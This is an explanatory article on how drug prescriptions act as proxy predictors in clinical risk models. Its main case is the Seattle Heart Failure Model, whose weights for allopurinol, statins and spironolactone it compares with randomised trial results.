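# Proxy predictors and underlying risk factors in clinical prediction models

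## What a proxy predictor is, and how a drug comes to predict an outcome

A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses facts about a patient to estimate the risk of an outcome, such as a stroke within ten years or death during a hospital stay. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to monitor, treat or refer. The facts are called predictors, and a predictor need not cause the outcome. Smoking predicts strokes and also causes them. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of carrying a cigarette lighter. This predicts strokes too, but only because smokers carry lighters, so throwing the lighter away would not prevent a stroke.

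The lighter is a proxy predictor, a model input that predicts the outcome because it is associated with something else that affects the outcome, not because it has an effect of its own. Smoking is the underlying risk factor, the condition or exposure that changes the chance of the outcome, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The word "underlying" is needed because medical writers use "risk factor" for both causes and mere correlates. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) single out this ambiguity in *Reflection on modern methods* as a source of persistent confusion.

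Prescriptions make especially good proxies because doctors usually write them for an illness. For example, one well-known calculator of survival in heart failure raises a patient's estimated risk if the patient takes allopurinol, a drug for gout.

### From the record to the formula

In *Patient-Level Prediction*, a guide from the research network OHDSI, Rijnbeek and Reps describe how researchers build such a model from electronic health records. The researchers choose a group of patients, a starting point for each patient (the index date), an outcome, and a period in which to look for it. In the guide's main example, the index date is the date of a patient's first prescription of an ACE inhibitor, a drug for high blood pressure, and the outcome is angioedema, a dangerous swelling, within the following year. The researchers then convert each patient's record up to the index date into columns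 of numbers. For example, the column for a drug or diagnosis holds 1 if the patient had it during the year before the index date, and 0 otherwise. The candidate predictors for the angioedema model are sex, age, all conditions, all drugs and drug groups, and the number of visits.

A zero in one of these columns can mean either that the patient did not have the condition or that nobody recorded it. Rijnbeek and Reps give the example of a patient whose record first mentions hypertension four months after the index date. The column for earlier hypertension holds 0, but the patient's blood pressure may have been normal until then, or it may have been high but unrecorded. The algorithm that fits the model cannot distinguish these cases. A condition can therefore be missing from the table even though the drug that treats it is there.

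With so many columns, researchers often leave the choice among them to an automatic procedure. Stepwise regression adds or removes predictors one at a time, usually by a test of statistical significance. Penalised regression fits all the weights together but penalises large ones. In LASSO, its best-known form, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a predictor keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the weight adds to the penalty. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each concentrating on the patients whom earlier trees predicted badly, and uses a column when splitting the patients on it reduces the remaining error. These procedures differ a good deal in quality. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (Dyer, 2025) reports heavy criticism of stepwise regression, which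 makes a model look better than it is. But all three select columns by how well the predictions match the outcomes, and none accounts for what causes what.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the result with a published model of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a deep vein, in patients with cancer. Its developers began with twenty candidate predictors and used LASSO and backward selection to reduce them to two, the site of the tumour and the blood level of D-dimer. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun, so it does not cause the clot. This is not a flaw in a model meant to identify patients likely to have a clot.

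A drug enters a model on the same terms as any other predictor. QRISK3, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, was built partly by hand. Its developers chose new candidate predictors from research and guidelines, including corticosteroids and the newer antipsychotics, then applied a numerical rule to data on 7.9 million people. According to Dyer, a yes-or-no candidate was included if its adjusted hazard ratio was below 0.90 or above 1.10 and the association was significant at the 0.01 level. (An adjusted hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, with the other model inputs held fixed.) A drug that damages arteries could pass this test, and so could a harmless drug that doctors give to people whose arteries are already damaged.

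A selection procedure can keep a predictor that doesn't contribute to the outcome, even when the data include the variables that explain the association. Dyer describes a study of whether abnormal electrocardiograms contribute to disability in older adults. The association disappeared when the researchers used medical knowledge to choose what to adjust for (age, sex, physical activity, obesity, diabetes, education, income, and diseases of the heart, lungs and brain), but it remained when they used stepwise selection on the same data.

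### The missing condition

Epidemiologists represent such situations with a causal diagram, in which every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The diagram for a proxy drug includes a condition, a drug and an outcome. One arrow runs from the condition to the drug, because doctors prescribe the drug for that condition. Another runs from the condition to the outcome, because the condition contributes to it. No arrow runs from the drug to the outcome.

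The drug and the outcome are still associated in the data because a path runs backwards along the first arrow from the drug to the condition, then forwards to the outcome. Dyer explains that an open "backdoor" path like this carries a statistical association, and that an analyst can block it by holding constant a variable on the path. Here the only such variable is the condition. If the record omits the condition, the path stays open, and the model can get information about the condition only from the drug's column.

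This is called confounding by indication. A drug appears linked to an outcome because the illness that led to the prescription affects that outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives several examples. Doctors tend to give COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, to patients already prone to bleeding in the gut, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding. They often start insulin late in diabetes, when heart attacks are already more likely, so insulin can appear to cause them.

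*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* (Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola, 2021) describes how the researchers traced the origin of one such association in their own Finnish cohort study of blood-pressure drugs and deaths from prostate cancer. In a preliminary analysis, men who took diuretics died of the cancer at 2.61 times the rate of men who did not (95% confidence interval 2.22 to 3.06). The ratio was highest, at 3.17, in men who had taken low doses for a year or less, whereas a drug that does harm as it accumulates should show the opposite pattern. Furosemide and spironolactone accounted for most of the excess. Doctors use both to treat fluid retention, which is common in terminal cancer. When the researchers excluded spironolactone and furosemide-type diuretics, the hazard ratio fell to 1.25 (1.05 to 1.49). The small remaining excess may reflect further confounding or an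 effect of the other diuretics, and we cannot tell which from the figure alone.

Siltari and colleagues wanted to know what the drugs do, so for them the 2.61 was an error, but it would have been useful to someone building a model to predict who will die of prostate cancer. A new furosemide prescription is a sign that the disease has advanced. It is easy to obtain and comes with a date, and many records contain no better sign.

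### One drug in two hospitals

An invented example shows how such a predictor can perform well or fail completely. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a condition that is not in their records. Of those 200, 80% take a certain drug, as do 5% of the other 800. The outcome occurs in 30% of patients with the condition and 5% of those without it. The drug has no effect on the outcome.

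There are then 200 takers, 160 with the condition and 40 without. The outcome occurs in 48 of those with the condition and 2 of those without, so the risk among takers is 50 in 200, or 25%. Of the 800 non-takers, 40 have the condition and 760 do not. The outcome occurs in 12 of those with the condition and 38 of those without, so the risk among non-takers is 50 in 800, or 6.25%. Takers therefore have four times the risk of non-takers, and a model with the drug as its only input will assign 25% to takers and 6.25% to non-takers.

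Any of the selection procedures would keep this drug because it reduces the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 0.090 if the model predicts the overall rate of 10% for everybody, and 0.084 if it uses the drug. It would be 0.080 if the condition itself had been recorded and the model used that instead, so the drug provides more than half of the improvement that the true cause would.

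The standard measures of performance are just as favourable. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. At hospital A, half of the 100 patients with the outcome take the drug, compared with a sixth of the 900 without it. If we pair each patient who has the outcome with each who doesn't, the model ranks 41.7% of the pairs correctly because only the patient with the outcome takes the drug. In another 50%, both or neither take it, so their scores tie, which counts as half a success. The AUROC is therefore 0.417 plus 0.25, or about 0.67. The condition itself would have given 0.72. Rijnbeek and Reps put most published prediction models between 0.6 and 0.8, so a model using only an inert drug would fall within the usual range.

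Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, and here it is exact. It needs a separate check because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though nobody would then seem to need major surgery.

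Researchers usually begin with internal validation, which tests the model on other patients from the same source. Hospital A's model would pass, because a random quarter of its patients held back for testing would show the same pattern, apart from chance variation. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a hospital or setting that supplied none of its training data. Suppose the model is tested at hospital B, which has the same number of patients, the same 20% with the condition and the same risks of 30% and 5%. Only the prescribing differs, with 20% of patients taking the drug both among those who have the condition and among those who don't.

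| | Patients | With the condition | Outcomes | Observed risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, takers | 200 | 160 | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| Hospital A, non-takers | 800 | 40 | 50 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Hospital B, takers | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| Hospital B, non-takers | 800 | 160 | 80 | 10% | 6.25% |

The disease is the same at hospital B, but takers and non-takers there both have a 10% risk, and the AUROC is 0.5. If doctors gave extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would select the 200 takers, 160 of whom do not have the condition, and miss 160 of the 200 patients who do. The average squared gap is now 0.096, worse than the 0.090 hospital B would get by predicting 10% for everyone.

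A common check, comparing the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the outcome, would miss all this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) calls this mean calibration, the least demanding of four levels. At hospital B, a fifth of the patients have a predicted risk of 25% and the rest have one of 6.25%, which averages 10%, the same as the overall rate. The failure appears at the next level, which adds the calibration slope, a measure of whether the predictions spread out as far as the real risks do. The target slope is 1, and lower values mean that the predictions are too extreme. Here the slope is 0 because the real risks do not differ between the groups. A calibration curve, which plots observed rates against predicted risks, would be flat.

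The average prediction is right only because the two hospitals prescribe the drug to the same share of patients. If hospital B had given it to 40% of all its patients, the average prediction would have been 13.75%, and even the simplest check would have suggested a problem. The model can also perform worse even when prescribing is still partly linked to the condition. If hospital B gave the drug to half of the patients with the condition and an eighth of the others, takers would still have about twice the risk of non-takers, but the AUROC would be 0.58, and the average prediction would again be correct at 10%. One should expect differences of degree like this in practice. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) found that some hospitals recorded obesity as a diagnosis more often than others, although their patients had similar body mass indexes, and that strong predictors at one hospital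 could be useless at another.

### What happens when the record holds the condition

Suppose hospital A starts to record the condition without error. Patients with the condition have a 30% risk and the rest have a 5% risk, whether or not they take the drug. The drug therefore adds no predictive information beyond the condition, and a regression on both gives the drug a weight of zero.

Real diagnosis codes contain errors. Suppose the code catches 90% of the patients with the condition and wrongly labels 5% of those without it, regardless of who takes the drug. Among patients with the code, takers have a risk of 29.7% and non-takers 17.2%, because the mislabelled healthy patients are mostly non-takers. Among patients without the code, takers have a risk of 12.4% and non-takers 5.1%, because the missed cases are mostly takers. Within each group, the drug still helps distinguish patients with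 the condition from those without it. Adding the code to a simple linear regression lowers the drug's weight from 18.75 percentage points to 9.9, so even a fairly good code removes only about half of the false signal.

*Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) derives the general result for continuous outcomes. The bias in a drug's estimated effect is zero if the confounding condition is recorded without error, if the condition does not affect the outcome, or if it does not affect who gets the drug (as in hospital B). Otherwise some bias generally remains, and it tends to grow as the record becomes less accurate and as the condition affects prescribing more strongly. The paper's example is flu vaccination and death in old age. A doctor can see that a patient is frail and may decide about the vaccine accordingly, but the record holds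 only a rough substitute for frailty, so adjusting for it does not fully account for the frailty the doctor saw.

They also identify an exception, which occurs when the prescriber has no more information than the record contains. A doctor who starts an antidepressant may be unaware that the patient buys sedatives over the counter, and so acts on the same incomplete list of medicines that the analyst later sees. Adjusting for the recorded value is then enough, even though it is wrong, because the doctor based the prescription on that value. How much a drug can reveal about a patient therefore depends on how much the doctor knew that was not recorded.

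A study of real patients supports the arithmetic. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023) examined whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to the usual intravenous fluids affects deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Pooled randomised trials had already found that it makes no difference on average. The study used the records of 18,121 intensive-care patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital, 3,559 of whom had received albumin. As the researchers adjusted for more of the confounders that medical experts had listed, their estimate came to agree with the trials. The choice of statistical method and the timing of treatment also affected the estimate, so adjusting for more confounders was necessary but not enough. Intensive-care records are unusually full, with vital signs and laboratory results throughout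 the stay, and a clinic's list of codes and prescriptions offers much less to adjust for.

### Drugs that do have an effect

Hospital A's table does not prove that the drug is inert. The table would look the same if a different drug quadrupled the risk of anyone who took it, from 6.25% to 25%, and doctors prescribed it to a fifth of patients without regard to the condition. Hospital A would again record 50 outcomes among 200 takers and 50 among 800 non-takers, and the model would be identical, with the same AUROC. At hospital B, this second drug would still raise risk to 25%, so the model would still work, although real effects can also vary between hospitals. More data of the same kind from hospital A could not distinguish the two drugs, even though they can predict differently at another hospital.

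Most drugs have an effect of their own and also carry information about the patient. If the drug in the original hospital A halved the risk of everyone who took it, the 160 takers with the condition would have 24 outcomes instead of 48, and the 40 others would have 1 instead of 2. The takers' risk would be 12.5%, still twice the non-takers' 6.25%. The drug would appear to double the risk, because without it the takers would have four times the risk of the non-takers. Someone who read the model's weight as advice would stop a treatment that works. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) found this kind of mistake, reading a predictor as a cause, in 14 of 47 prediction studies.

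### Proxy outcomes

Much of the literature on medical algorithms uses "proxy" for a different problem, the proxy outcome, which is a quantity that a model predicts in place of the one its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard case. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illness, but the algorithm predicted the cost of their care. Because unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

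The error in such an algorithm lies in its target, so it would remain even if every input were a true cause of illness. Hospital A's model has a correct target but an input whose meaning depends on local habits. Adding an accurate record of the condition improves that model, whereas adding information to a model with a proxy outcome can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict medical costs on synthetic data patterned on the records behind the 2019 study. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model would have enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, because past costs predict future spending better than they predict sickness.

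The two problems can occur in the same model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. None of them has much to do with strokes, but all are common in the records of people who see doctors often. Such people also have more chances to be diagnosed, and as Bastani notes, a diagnosis enters the record only if the patient visits. Those predictors may partly have reflected how likely a doctor was to record a stroke.

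## Gout drugs and statins in a heart failure survival calculator

The Seattle Heart Failure Model estimates how long someone with heart failure will live, and it predicts shorter survival for patients who take the gout drug allopurinol. Wayne Levy, a cardiologist at the University of Washington, and thirteen co-authors published it in *The Seattle Heart Failure Model* (2006). In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, and 5% to 75% of patients die within a year, depending on its severity.

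The model is a good test case because its weights are public and several of its drugs have gone through randomised trials. These trials assign the drug by chance, so takers and non-takers do not differ systematically at the start, and a difference in deaths measures the drug's effect. We can therefore compare a drug's weight, which came from doctors' prescribing habits, with the effect measured in a trial.

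### How the calculator uses a prescription

The developers used data from 1,125 patients in PRAISE1, a trial of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine. According to the University of Washington's *About SHFM*, these patients had severe symptoms (class IIIB or IV on the four-class New York Heart Association scale). Their ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber expels with each beat, was below 30%. During the trial, 403 patients died. Levy's team used stepwise selection to choose the predictors for a Cox model, which assumes that each predictor multiplies the death rate by a fixed factor, its hazard ratio. Each predictor's weight is the natural logarithm of its hazard ratio, so adding weights amounts to multiplying hazard ratios.

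The inputs include age, sex, symptom class, ejection fraction, blood pressure, diuretic dose, and whether coronary disease caused the heart failure. They also include blood levels of sodium, cholesterol, haemoglobin and uric acid, and the percentage of white cells that are lymphocytes. The user ticks boxes for other drugs and implanted devices. Medical Algorithms, an online reference, gives the weights and the formula for turning them into a prediction. If a patient's weights add up to S, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−0.0405 × t × e^S). A total of 0 gives a 96% chance of surviving one year, and a total of 1.7 gives an 80% chance.

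The weight for allopurinol is 0.452. Since e^0.452 is 1.57, a patient taking the drug has an estimated death rate 57% higher than an otherwise identical patient who is not. The weight for statins, which lower cholesterol, is −0.462, a hazard ratio of 0.63. For potassium-sparing diuretics, such as spironolactone, the online list at Medical Algorithms gives a weight of −0.311, a hazard ratio of 0.73. *Validation of Mortality Risk Stratification Models for Cardiovascular Disease* (Nakayama, Osaki and Shimokawa, 2011) gives the hazard ratio as 0.74, which corresponds to a weight of −0.301, so the online figure is probably an error.

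The developers tested the model on five other groups totaling 9,942 patients. In each group, predicted one-year survival was within three percentage points of actual survival, and the overall AUROC was 0.729.

### Which weights came from the patients

A regression can estimate a drug's weight only if some patients take the drug and others do not. PRAISE1 lacked that comparison for some treatments. *Performance of prognostic risk scores in chronic heart failure patients* (Canepa, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reports that 99% of its patients took an ACE inhibitor or a related drug, and that none took a beta-blocker or had an implanted defibrillator. For treatments missing from their data, Levy and his co-authors took hazard ratios from published studies, including the 0.66 for beta-blockers and almost certainly the 0.77 for ACE inhibitors. *Prophylactic ICD Survival Benefit Prediction* (Rav-Acha,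 Dadon and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the weights for the clinical predictors came from the PRAISE1 patients, while those for a subset of drugs and devices came from the literature.

The weights for statins and allopurinol come from PRAISE1. *Applying the Seattle Heart Failure Model in the Office Setting* (Williams and Agarwal, 2018) reports that 8% of the trial's patients took statins and 10% took allopurinol, or roughly 90 and 110 people. The trial randomised only amlodipine. Each patient's own doctor had decided whether to prescribe the other two drugs, so the weights compare patients whose doctors chose to prescribe each drug with patients whose doctors did not.

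The origin of the weight for potassium-sparing diuretics is less clear. The developers' website lists these drugs among the predictors that stepwise selection found in PRAISE1. But Williams and Agarwal describe an original model with the same predictors except this one, which they treat as a later addition. Canepa and colleagues report that only 3% of PRAISE1 patients took an aldosterone blocker, such as spironolactone. That would be about 34 people, too few for a reliable estimate, although others may have taken other potassium-sparing diuretics, such as amiloride.

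### What allopurinol may stand for

Allopurinol blocks xanthine oxidase, an enzyme that produces uric acid. Too much uric acid can form crystals in the joints, which causes gout. In heart failure, uric acid often rises for reasons connected with the severity of the disease. Pavlusova, Jarkovsky and colleagues (2019) give three reasons in *Hyperuricemia treatment in acute heart failure patients*: the enzyme becomes more active, the kidneys excrete less uric acid, and diuretics raise the level further. A prescription for allopurinol can therefore be a sign of failing kidneys or of years on high doses of diuretics.

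The PRAISE1 patients fit this account. *Uric acid level and allopurinol use as risk markers of mortality* analyzes 1,152 participants in the trial, with all allopurinol users in one group and the rest divided into quarters by uric acid level. After adjustment, allopurinol users died at 1.65 times the rate of the lowest quarter (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.23), and the highest quarter died at 1.35 times the rate of the lowest (1.07 to 1.72). Both groups had worse kidney function than the others, more patients in the worst symptom class, and heavier use of diuretics. The 1.65 does not independently confirm the calculator's 1.57, because both come from the same trial.

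The Seattle model includes symptom class and diuretic dose as inputs, so it can account for them directly. It has no direct measure of kidney function, although two of the rival scores that Canepa and colleagues tested do. The Seattle model can pick up kidney function only through imperfect signs, such as allopurinol use and uric acid.

Kidney function probably explains only part of the link between allopurinol and lower survival. Pavlusova and colleagues followed 3,160 Czech patients after a hospital stay for acute heart failure. The median filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, was 44 in patients treated with allopurinol and 60 in patients without high uric acid. Five years later, 31.7% of the treated group were alive, compared with 53.7% of those without high uric acid. The researchers then matched patients on 14 characteristics, including kidney function, ejection fraction and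 diuretic use. After matching, 32.4% of the treated group and 42.0% of the comparison group were alive at five years, which narrowed the gap from 22 points to just under 10. The remaining gap could reflect unmeasured illness or some effect of the drug, though most of these patients took a low dose.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the association. NEJM's *Allopurinol in gout and heart failure* (2010) summarises Thanassoulis and colleagues' study of 25,000 Canadian patients with heart failure. Patients with a history of gout were more likely to die or return to hospital with heart failure. Allopurinol had no significant association with these events in the whole population, but among patients with gout, those who took it had significantly fewer. Restricting the comparison to gout patients holds the reason for the prescription roughly constant, which the Seattle model cannot do because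 it has no input for gout. The groups are still not equal, because gout patients who get allopurinol may also get better care in general.

### Why entering uric acid does not remove the drug's weight

Allopurinol use can add information even though the calculator already asks for uric acid, because the drug lowers uric acid. A patient whose level was 11 mg/dL before treatment may have a level of 6 afterwards, and the calculator receives only the 6. This laboratory result is accurate, but it does not show how high the level would be without the drug.

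A randomised trial, EXACT-HF, allows a rough estimate of this. *Effects of Xanthine Oxidase Inhibition in Hyperuricemic Heart Failure Patients* (Givertz, Anstrom and colleagues, 2015) found that after 12 weeks allopurinol had lowered uric acid by 4.2 mg/dL more than placebo had. Each mg/dL has a weight of 0.062 in the Seattle model, so this fall lowers the total by 0.26 and the estimated death rate by 23%. If the patient's outlook has not changed, allopurinol would need a weight of +0.26 to bring the estimate back to where it was. That is more than half of the drug's actual weight of 0.452. The remaining 0.19, a hazard ratio of about 1.21, would reflect kidney disease and everything else that a history of gout may indicate.

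This division is only illustrative. The target dose in EXACT-HF was high, at 600 mg a day. If the PRAISE1 patients took less, their uric acid would have fallen less and the correction would be smaller. But the arithmetic shows why a drug can keep a large positive weight in a model that also includes the blood result it treats.

In EXACT-HF, the median uric acid level in the allopurinol group fell from 11.0 to 6.0 in 12 weeks. If a user updates the calculator for a patient with the same change, entering the lower level and ticking the allopurinol box, the patient's estimated death rate rises by 15%, although the laboratory result has improved. Ticking the box without updating the uric acid level raises the estimate by 57%.

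### What the randomised trials found

Two trials tested whether blocking xanthine oxidase helps people with heart failure. Givertz and colleagues summarise the earlier one, OPT-CHF, in which Hare and colleagues randomised 405 patients with moderate to severe heart failure to six months of placebo or oxypurinol, the active metabolite of allopurinol. Oxypurinol had no clinical benefit overall. Patients who began with uric acid of at least 9.5 mg/dL seemed to do better on it, but the researchers chose this subgroup only after the trial.

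The EXACT-HF trial tested that lead. Givertz and colleagues enrolled 253 patients with uric acid of 9.5 mg/dL or more and an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and gave them allopurinol or a placebo for 24 weeks. The main outcome classed each patient as improved, unchanged or worse, based on deaths, treatment for worsening heart failure, and the patient's own assessment. On allopurinol, 45% got worse and 13% improved, compared with 46% and 19% on placebo, a difference well within what chance could produce. Neither quality of life nor walking distance improved.

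These results give no reason to prescribe allopurinol for heart failure, but they don't rule out an effect on survival in either direction. In EXACT-HF, eight of the 128 patients on allopurinol died, as did seven of the 125 on placebo. From these counts, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks runs from about 0.4 to 3.0, which includes a halving of deaths, a doubling, and the calculator's own 1.57. By the usual formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 150 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.57, and EXACT-HF had 15. Givertz and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may have been too small and too short, and they note a possible reduction in hospital stays for heart failure (hazard ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.16). The evidence for treating allopurinol as a proxy therefore comes mainly from who takes it and from what happens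 to its association with survival when researchers compare similar patients.

The statin trials were large enough to show whether the drugs improve outcomes in heart failure. *Statins in the Prevention and Treatment of Heart Failure* reports that CORONA enrolled 5,011 patients aged 60 or over whose heart failure came from coronary disease, and that GISSI-HF enrolled 4,574 adults with heart failure of any cause. Both compared 10 mg of rosuvastatin a day with a placebo, for a median of 32.8 months in CORONA and 46.8 months in GISSI-HF. The main outcome in CORONA combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. GISSI-HF had two main outcomes: death from any cause, and a combination of death and cardiovascular hospital admission. Rosuvastatin did not significantly reduce the main outcomes in either trial, although patients taking it in CORONA had fewer cardiovascular admissions.

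According to *Choosing statins*, LDL cholesterol fell by 45% in CORONA, so the drug had its usual effect on cholesterol, but mortality did not differ between the groups. If the calculator's 0.63 were the effect of taking a statin, it would mean 37% fewer deaths, and detecting that also takes about 150 deaths. Even if only 5% of its patients had died each year, CORONA alone would have recorded more than 600 deaths, so it is very unlikely to have missed an effect this large.

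Some researchers still consider the question open. *Use of Statins in Heart Failure with Preserved Ejection Fraction* points out that both trials used a low dose of a statin that penetrates heart muscle poorly, and that later observational studies found lower mortality among statin users with weak hearts. *Statin Use in Heart Failure*, an editorial, reopens the question based on an observational study of 15,010 patients. A different statin might do better. But observational studies compare patients who were prescribed a statin with patients who were not, the same kind of comparison that produced the 0.63, so they cannot show that the trials were wrong. Current guidelines advise against routinely starting a statin for this kind of heart failure, but allow patients who already take one for another reason to continue.

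It is harder to say what statin use was a proxy for among the PRAISE1 patients than what allopurinol use was. The few who took a statin in the early 1990s may have had more attentive doctors or a better outlook than the trial recorded. With only about 90 users, chance may also have enlarged the statin weight, and stepwise selection tends to pick predictors whose estimated effects chance has enlarged. Cholesterol probably contributed as well, in the reverse of the uric acid problem. Low cholesterol raises the calculator's estimated risk because it is often a sign of wasting in severe heart failure, but a statin lowers cholesterol without wasting. If a statin brought a patient's total cholesterol from 200 to 150 mg/dL, the cholesterol term alone would raise the estimated death rate by 14%. A negative weight on statins would help to offset this error.

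Spironolactone is the only one of the three drugs whose number in the calculator agrees with a trial of survival. In that trial, RALES, investigators randomised 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, already on ACE inhibitors and loop diuretics, to 25 mg of spironolactone a day or a placebo (Unbound Medicine, *Aldosterone receptor antagonists spironolactone and eplerenone for congestive heart failure*). According to the drug's label, spironolactone reduced the risk of death by 30% (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%; Pfizer, *14.1 Heart Failure*). The calculator's 0.74 implies a 26% lower death rate, well inside that range. Later trials of related drugs had similar results. In a meta-analysis of four trials with 13,846 patients, Jhund (2024) found a hazard ratio of 0.77 for cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure.

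The agreement is expected if the developers took 0.74 from RALES, and the trial then supports the number. If they fitted it to PRAISE1 instead, the agreement was lucky, because this benefit can be completely invisible in ordinary records. In the European registry that Canepa and colleagues used, 61.4% of the patients who died within a year had been taking an aldosterone blocker, compared with 59.5% of the survivors. A simple comparison would suggest that the drugs have no effect. The most likely explanation is that doctors gave them to sicker patients, whose higher risk offset the benefit. RALES also does not cover every drug included under the calculator's tick box, since amiloride is a potassium-sparing diuretic but works differently from spironolactone.

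### Accuracy in later patients

A calculator's predictions can still be accurate when one of its weights misstates a drug's effect. Allopurinol still marked high-risk patients two decades after PRAISE1. In the European registry, which enrolled patients between 2011 and 2013, 29.3% of those who died had been taking the drug, compared with 20.0% of survivors. These percentages imply that about 11.6% of users and 7.4% of non-users died within a year, a ratio of nearly 1.6. Unlike the calculator's 1.57, this ratio is not adjusted for other inputs, but it suggests that allopurinol use was still a useful proxy for risk.

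The calculator as a whole ranked the registry's 6,161 outpatients about as well as it had ranked the original validation groups, with an AUROC of 0.714. This was the lowest of the four scores that Canepa and colleagues compared, though the highest, MAGGIC's, was only 0.743. The calculator also underestimated mortality in every risk group except the highest. Canepa and colleagues suspect this was because its weight for implanted defibrillators came from trials conducted before today's drug combinations were common, but they did not test this by changing the weight.

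The statin weight could also have caused the error, since 62% of the registry's patients took a statin and each received a 37% reduction in estimated death rate. No study here shows that it did, and one result counts against a simple version of the idea. Williams and Agarwal applied the calculator to 26,851 patients of the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, 58% of whom took statins. Predicted and observed survival at one year were both 87%. This match is weaker evidence because the records did not contain symptom class, so the researchers assigned every patient a value of 2.5. A value of 2 or 3 would have made the predictions slightly too low or too high. The model separated these patients by risk less well, with a C-statistic (the equivalent of the AUROC for survival data) of 0.66 for deaths within a year.

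Results from Japan also varied with the patients. Nakayama and colleagues studied 2,472 people admitted to one hospital with cardiovascular disease, many of whom did not have heart failure. The AUROC at one year was 0.777, and predicted survival was 93.2%, close to the observed 94.7%. They list allopurinol among the inputs, but their printed formula has no term for it, so their result may not be evidence about the drug's weight. *Validation and Recalibration of Seattle Heart Failure Model* (2019) covers 2,470 patients admitted with acute heart failure. Among those with a low ejection fraction, the C-statistic was 0.75, but the model overestimated survival. Replacing the baseline survival, which is the same for every patient, corrected this without changing the drug weights. The same correction did not work for patients whose ejection fraction was 40% or more.

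### "Adding" a drug on the screen

All of these studies checked predictions for patients as they were. The calculator's developers also offered it as a way to estimate how much longer a patient would live on further treatment. In the University of Washington press release *Seattle Heart Failure Model is able to accurately predict survival* (2006), Levy calls this the model's unique feature. His example is a patient on digoxin and a diuretic who would live about four years on average. An ACE inhibitor extends this to five years, a beta-blocker to six and a half, an aldosterone blocker to eight, and an implanted defibrillator to nine and a half.

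Trials supported every treatment in Levy's example, but the online versions do not limit users to such treatments. QxMD's *Seattle Heart Failure Model* invites users to "add" a therapy by selecting it and then recalculate survival. MDCalc's *Seattle Heart Failure Model* also suggests adjusting the inputs to estimate the impact of further drugs or devices, and it lists its boxes for allopurinol and statins beside the one for ACE inhibitors. However, MDCalc states that the tool makes no explicit treatment recommendations.

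The table shows the effect of ticking one box for a patient whose estimated chance of surviving the year is 80%, with all other inputs unchanged.

| Box ticked | Hazard ratio | Where the number came from | New one-year survival | Deaths in randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin | 0.63 | PRAISE1 patients | 87% | No significant reduction (CORONA, GISSI-HF) |
| Beta-blocker | 0.66 | Published trials | 86% | Reduced |
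| Potassium-sparing diuretic | 0.74 | Accounts conflict | 85% | Reduced by 30% with spironolactone (RALES) |
| ACE inhibitor | 0.77 | Almost certainly published trials | 84% | Reduced |
| Allopurinol | 1.57 | PRAISE1 patients | 70% | Too few to tell (EXACT-HF) |

Adding a statin produces the largest apparent gain of any drug in the calculator, although statins did not reduce deaths in two large trials. For a gout patient already taking allopurinol, unticking the allopurinol box raises predicted survival even more, from 70% to 80%, but nothing in the trials suggests that stopping the drug would help. The screen does not distinguish these numbers from the ones for beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors.

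Specialists can misread such a weight too. In explaining why they expected allopurinol to help, Givertz and colleagues write that the Seattle model treats its use as "a marker of improved survival". The weight is positive, so the model actually treats it as a marker of worse survival. The mistake probably did little harm, since the main reason for the trial was the subgroup result in OPT-CHF, but it shows how easily a reader can assume that a treatment lowers the predicted risk.

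Even a weight from a good trial can mislead when a user adds it to the others. Williams and Agarwal left the later treatment weights out of their analysis because a drug may act partly through blood pressure or another input that the calculator already counts. Entering both the drug and the improved measurement would then count some of the benefit twice. Trials also exclude patients for whom a treatment may be unsafe. RALES excluded people with moderate kidney failure or high potassium, as the American Academy of Family Physicians notes in a review of spironolactone. The Seattle model doesn't include either condition as an input, so it predicts the same benefit for these patients as for anyone else.

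Newer tools can avoid some of these problems by limiting which treatments a user can add. In August the trade publication DAIC (2026) described a calculator that estimates results for combinations of five classes of heart failure drugs. Its inputs include kidney function and potassium, and its treatment options don't include statins or allopurinol.

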